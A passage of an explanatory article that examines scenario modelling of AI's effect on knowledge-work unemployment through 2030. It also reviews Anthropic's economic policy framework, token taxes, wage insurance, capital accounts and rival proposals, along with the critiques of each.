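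Next, demand for knowledge workers falls, mainly because AI automates more tasks than it creates for people. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent of the economy's tasks, does 90 percent of that work alone, and creates no new tasks, so people lose 27 percent of the economy's tasks (0.30 × 0.90). In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent, does three-quarters of that work alone, and creates one new task for every four it automates, so the net loss is about 7 percent (0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75).

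Augmentation also reduces the need for workers in this model because of an assumption about demand. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of it, but only enough to use half of the labor saved. Huang believes the extra demand would require more labor than AI saves. The paper acknowledges that demand grows that much in some published estimates and not in others, but the model's assumption rules out Huang's view from the start.

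The third step is about pay. Nearly all knowledge workers could keep their jobs if their wages fell far enough, but employers rarely cut pay quickly. The authors assume that wages close half of the gap to that level each year, and that firms lay off the workers they don't want to employ at the current wage.

Finally, displaced workers have to find other jobs, mostly in growing occupations outside knowledge work. A software engineer can't become an electrician in a month. In the model, a job search outside the worker's own group is normally about a sixth as effective as one within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to a twenty-fifth, on the reasoning that so many people would be trying to switch at once.

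The scenarios lead to very different economies by the start of 2030. The row for tasks lost is calculated from the paper's assumptions, as above.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Tasks people lose, after new ones | 1% | about 7% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
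| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent, and only its lower end. Even a technology that transforms knowledge work as much as the substantial scenario assumes would leave unemployment below 5 percent. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and that businesses adopt quickly, according to the scenario's interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

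The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is about 60 percent today. In the extreme scenario it falls to 45 percent, but the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and all of the extra income goes to owners. Pay outside knowledge work is a third higher than it would have been, while knowledge workers who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less.

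Amodei has spoken of 10 to 20 percent unemployment alongside growth of 5 to 10 percent a year. None of the three scenarios produces that combination. Unemployment is 4.6 percent when growth is 5.4 percent, and it reaches double digits only with growth of more than 15 percent. Other settings might produce his combination, for instance if AI automated a lot of work without doing it much better than people.

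The unemployment figure also depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust at once, and overall unemployment was only 3.1 percent, but knowledge workers' pay was 42 percent lower than it would have been without AI. With the same amount of automation and wages that barely move, unemployment reached 15.2 percent. So Amodei could be right about what AI will do to office work but wrong about unemployment, because people accepted much lower pay.

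The model can't be used to test his more specific claim, about half of entry-level jobs, because every knowledge worker in it, from first-year analyst to managing director, is equally likely to lose their job. In the extreme scenario, employment in knowledge work falls by 21.5 percent, or more than 20 million jobs. If most of those losses were among beginners, they could easily amount to half of entry-level jobs.

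### How much weight the scenarios can bear

The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that they aren't predictions. Their model also leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. It has no recessions or financial crises, and displaced workers who spend less don't cause further job losses, so it may be missing the mechanism by which unemployment would reach Amodei's higher figure. It also has no rapid progress in robotics, which would leave fewer manual jobs for displaced workers to move into. Nor does it include anything governments might do to help, which could make the outcome better than the model suggests.

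Anthropic asked outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, to comment on a draft, without asking them to endorse it. Anthropic summarizes their criticisms without saying who made each one. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, or that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

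The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They ran the answers through the model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every part, the median result was 4.6 percent unemployment in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario. About one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. These results reflect what the public expects of AI, and the public may underestimate what AI can already do. Only 24 percent thought it could already build and maintain a working software product.

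### Whether today's data can decide

In all three scenarios the economy looks much the same until the end of 2027. Almost all the difference in growth, pay and unemployment comes in the two years after that. An unemployment rate of 4 percent in late 2026 is therefore to be expected whether the rate in 2030 is 3.9 percent or 11.9 percent.

This is partly built into the model, because every scenario starts from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026, so the scenarios couldn't have differed today. The assumption is still reasonable. If AI is involved in between 1 and 2 percent of the economy's work, it couldn't yet have displaced many people, even if it is very disruptive. By the same reasoning, today's figures don't support Amodei's forecast, since they are compatible with nearly any forecast.

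McCrory's forecast and Amodei's can also both be right, because McCrory's runs only to July 2027, before the scenarios diverge, while Amodei's runs to May 2030. But the data so far do count against the early part of Amodei's range. Unemployment had not risen a year after his interview, the shortest time he allowed, and on the model's timing it wouldn't rise much in the second year either, even in the extreme scenario.

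Korinek and colleagues think it may become clear within a year or two which path the economy is on. They suggest watching the factors that drive the model, such as how many firms use AI, how much it raises productivity and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The extreme path would require the share of work involving AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years, which ought to be visible well before unemployment reaches 10 percent. Even the substantial scenario adds 1.6 percentage points to knowledge workers' unemployment rate by 2030, more than the one-point change that Anthropic's economists believe they can detect.

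## What Anthropic proposes governments do, and the objections

Amodei suggested a remedy, a "token tax", in the same May 2025 interview in which he gave his warning. Each time a company makes money from someone using its AI model, about 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. A token is the small unit of text by which AI companies bill their users. Amodei told Axios that the tax was "not in my economic interest" but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem".

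Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars but did not show how. The following arithmetic is not from Axios. To raise $1 trillion in a single year, a 3% tax would need about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the size of the US economy. If AI companies took in $1 trillion a year, the tax would raise $30 billion a year and take 33 years to reach $1 trillion. That $30 billion would pay $15,000 a year to 2 million people, about a fifth of the extra unemployed at the low end of Amodei's range.

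Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are more hopeful. They argue in *Token Taxes* that a surcharge on AI use, collected at the point of sale, could protect governments whose tax revenue shrinks as AI takes over work. But the rate would have to be far higher than 3 percent to replace much of the tax that workers now pay.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a collection of nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy analysts. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass propose paying $10,000 a year to employers who create formal trainee positions. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning would start by spending about $700 million a year on workers displaced by automation, an amount that a 3 percent token tax could raise from about $23 billion of revenue. Anthropic took a position on only a few of the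 ideas. It wanted faster permits for data centers and power lines, which would help its own business, and it said taxes on tokens or computing power "deserve serious study" even though they would cut its profits.

### What Anthropic would do now

In June 2026, Anthropic published its own program, the Economic Policy Framework, which ties the government's response mainly to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026).

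| Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier occupational licensing |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, basic-needs payments, rules that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with basic income, wealth funds and new taxes as candidates |

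Anthropic's proposals start with three foundations. First, statistical agencies would get more money to track AI, and AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to report how customers use their models and what happens to jobs. Second, a small government unit would follow AI's spread through each sector and flag early signs of trouble. Third, states would modernize the systems that pay unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, many of these systems took months to deliver emergency extensions, and they paid out billions of dollars improperly. Better measurement is probably the easiest proposal to defend, since nobody yet knows how much of the fall in hiring of young people is due to AI.

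Anthropic's main proposal for today's economy is a capital account, an investment account that the government opens and funds in a person's name. The federal government already provides such accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in the most exposed occupations, and eventually to every working-age adult. Owners could draw on the money for retraining or moving. The existing accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies as well.

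That last change makes some sense, because AI shares would probably do best if AI took over a lot of work, which is when displaced people would need the money. It could also create new buyers for Anthropic's shares as the company prepares to sell them to the public. But the accounts would provide little money within the period of Amodei's forecast. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 deposited in late 2026 would be worth about $1,270 in May 2030 and about $15,000 after 40 years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts do not help people displaced in the near term and says they have to start early to be worth anything later.

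Wage insurance, a temporary payment to someone who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, would work faster. The last American program covered people aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade, and paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A worker who went from $50,000 to $42,000 would have received $4,000 a year. In a note to his June 2026 essay, Amodei describes paying the whole difference, while Anthropic's framework says only that the payments would have a cap and a time limit.

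Wage insurance payments begin only when the person is working again, which gives them a reason to take a job sooner. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. It also cites studies from Canada and Germany with less encouraging results. The economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, add that the American program made little difference to people's long-run earnings, which eases the worry that it pushes them into bad jobs. But that evidence comes from older workers hurt by trade. It may not apply to a young analyst if, as Amodei expects, AI reaches similar occupations at the same time.

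The government would also have to decide who qualifies for a new program. Dynan and colleagues point out that it would be very hard to show that a particular person lost their job because of AI rather than something else. Covering everyone who is laid off avoids the problem but costs more. They suggest a compromise in which the government looks for signs of lasting change, such as mass layoffs or a shrinking occupation.

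Anthropic also proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. It acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Companies could also collect them for workers they would have kept anyway. The credits make most sense as temporary support during a short disruption. If the old work never comes back, they delay a move that the worker will still have to make.

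### Help for beginners

Most of these measures protect people who already have jobs, but Amodei's warning was about people starting out. A graduate who can't get hired by a law firm has no previous wage to insure and no employer to claim a retention credit for them. Most first-time job seekers also can't claim unemployment insurance. A firm that claims the credit to keep its existing staff might even hire fewer beginners.

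Anthropic's proposals do include some help for new entrants, who would be among the first adults to get capital accounts and could use employer-linked training programs. If unemployment reached around 10 percent, they could also receive basic-needs payments after a long search for work. Ball and Cass's subsidy for trainee positions addresses the problem more directly, because it pays employers to create the jobs Amodei expects to disappear.

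Dynan and colleagues give an economic reason for such a policy. A junior job is partly an apprenticeship, and firms have too little reason to provide one because trained people often leave for another employer. The shortage of junior jobs may be small as long as beginners do enough useful work to cover the cost of training them. If AI does that work instead, the shortage could become much larger, and the government might then have to encourage or subsidize employers to train beginners jointly.

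### If unemployment rises

If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic's priority would be longer unemployment insurance. The insurance now generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Extensions during downturns can start late and unevenly, so Anthropic would make them automatic and uniform across the states. It cites evidence that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic, while Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that people search harder as their benefits run out. These findings can both be true, because when jobs are scarce, searching harder may affect who gets a job more than how many people have one.

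People who had used up their benefits could receive monthly payments to cover food, housing and health care, with more for those who take jobs in fields short of staff, such as elder care. Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that make firms displace workers more slowly. It says these must apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone will lose business to the others. This is the most drastic of its proposals for responding to 10 percent unemployment, and also the vaguest, because Anthropic does not say what firms would have to do.

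Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for unemployment above historical peaks. Its candidates include a universal basic income, public wealth funds with stakes in AI, a higher capital gains tax and levies on AI use. The token tax, which Amodei had called reasonable a year earlier, is now one possibility among several. Huamani (2026) reported the announcement under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, which overstates what the company had offered.

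Anthropic gives no figure for the historical peak. If it means the 1933 peak, when US unemployment reached about 25 percent, even the top of Amodei's forecast would not trigger the measures meant for permanent job loss. If it means the postwar peak of nearly 15 percent in April 2020, the upper half of his range would trigger them.

Amodei is less hesitant in his accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that if displacement is large and permanently reduces demand for labor, a significant part of the labor force will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. He would also readily accept the inefficiency of wage insurance and retention credits, because he expects productivity gains from AI to offset it.

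Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. A 3 percent token tax would raise that much only if AI revenue reached about $170 trillion.

Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base, but that depends on who receives the new income. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, growth lowers federal debt after 30 years by 49 percent of GDP if all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If well-paid workers share in it, growth lowers the debt by 94 percent of GDP, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. This is a good argument for at least designing new taxes before anyone needs them.

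When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic pledged $200 million for a fund to test and evaluate economic policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship program in which people early in their careers help communities benefit from AI. Together the pledges equal about half a year's spending on Mittal and Manning's program. The money can help find out which policies work, but governments would have to pay nearly all the cost of carrying them out.

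### Where the plan is weakest

Anthropic's choice of the unemployment rate as the main trigger is hard to reconcile with its own economists' findings. In their extreme scenario, when wages adjusted immediately, knowledge workers' pay fell steeply but unemployment stayed low, so the main trigger would not have activated any measures beyond those for a normal economy. The unemployment rate also excludes people who give up looking for work. In the severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, but unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points because most of those who stop working leave the labor force.

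Anthropic recognizes the problem and says governments should also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of income. But it doesn't set levels at which any of these would trigger action. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could write such a trigger into law, for instance by having the government start buying company stock once capital's share of income passes a set level.

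Taxing AI use could discourage helpful uses along with harmful ones. A clinic that uses AI to see more patients would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to replace clerks. One answer is that companies will automate too much without a tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents an economic model in which laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other firms as well as the one that dismissed them. Each firm ignores the harm to the others, and both profits and workers' incomes end up lower. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. Retraining partly helps, while a basic income supports people without changing firms' decisions.

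But that is an argument for taxing the replacement of workers, while a token tax falls on every use of AI. A 3 percent tax would hardly affect adoption. It would add $300 to a $10,000 AI bill, which is unlikely to save the job of someone earning $60,000 or deter the clinic from using AI.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic sells the product whose effects it wants governments to cushion. Anthropic answers that it is not trying to displace workers and that voluntary restraint cannot replace rules for everyone. It is probably right that holding back alone would save few jobs, because it has several close competitors. But every AI company can make the same argument and keep selling while it waits for the rules.

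The timing of the costs also suits Anthropic. Taxpayers would fund wage insurance and retention credits from the start, and the credits would go to companies that adopt AI, including some of Anthropic's customers. AI companies would face levies only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and perhaps not even then. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund its recommendations, but it has not said how much it would pay beyond the $350 million.

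### Other plans and Washington's response

Google DeepMind, a rival AI developer with a similar commercial interest, has also compared policies. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for its DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies by how they would affect people's welfare and their power in a democracy, whether they would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible they are. A longer Google DeepMind study with the same title assesses 24 policies and favors introducing them in phases around a negative income tax. Under this tax, the government pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them, and reduces the payment as they earn more. It could reach a graduate who has never had a job, or someone whose pay has fallen, without waiting for unemployment to rise.

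In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan at Brookings proposes insurance to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. Dynan and colleagues do not endorse one particular plan, but they see a case for starting some programs on a small scale now, such as help for displaced workers and modest public purchases of shares. They note that when many Americans lost their jobs to competition from China, much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. Expanding small programs would be easier than creating new ones in a crisis, and help for displaced workers would be useful even if Amodei turned out to be wrong.

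On the day Anthropic published its framework, President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that "the public will become very rich", Huamani reports. He did not say what form this would take. Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies. The executive order on AI that Trump had signed the week before dealt with national security risks.

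Anthropic's plans for capital accounts and unemployment insurance would extend programs already in law. Its plan for wage insurance would take more work to put in place, because the old program's authorization lapsed and people who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022 cannot claim it.
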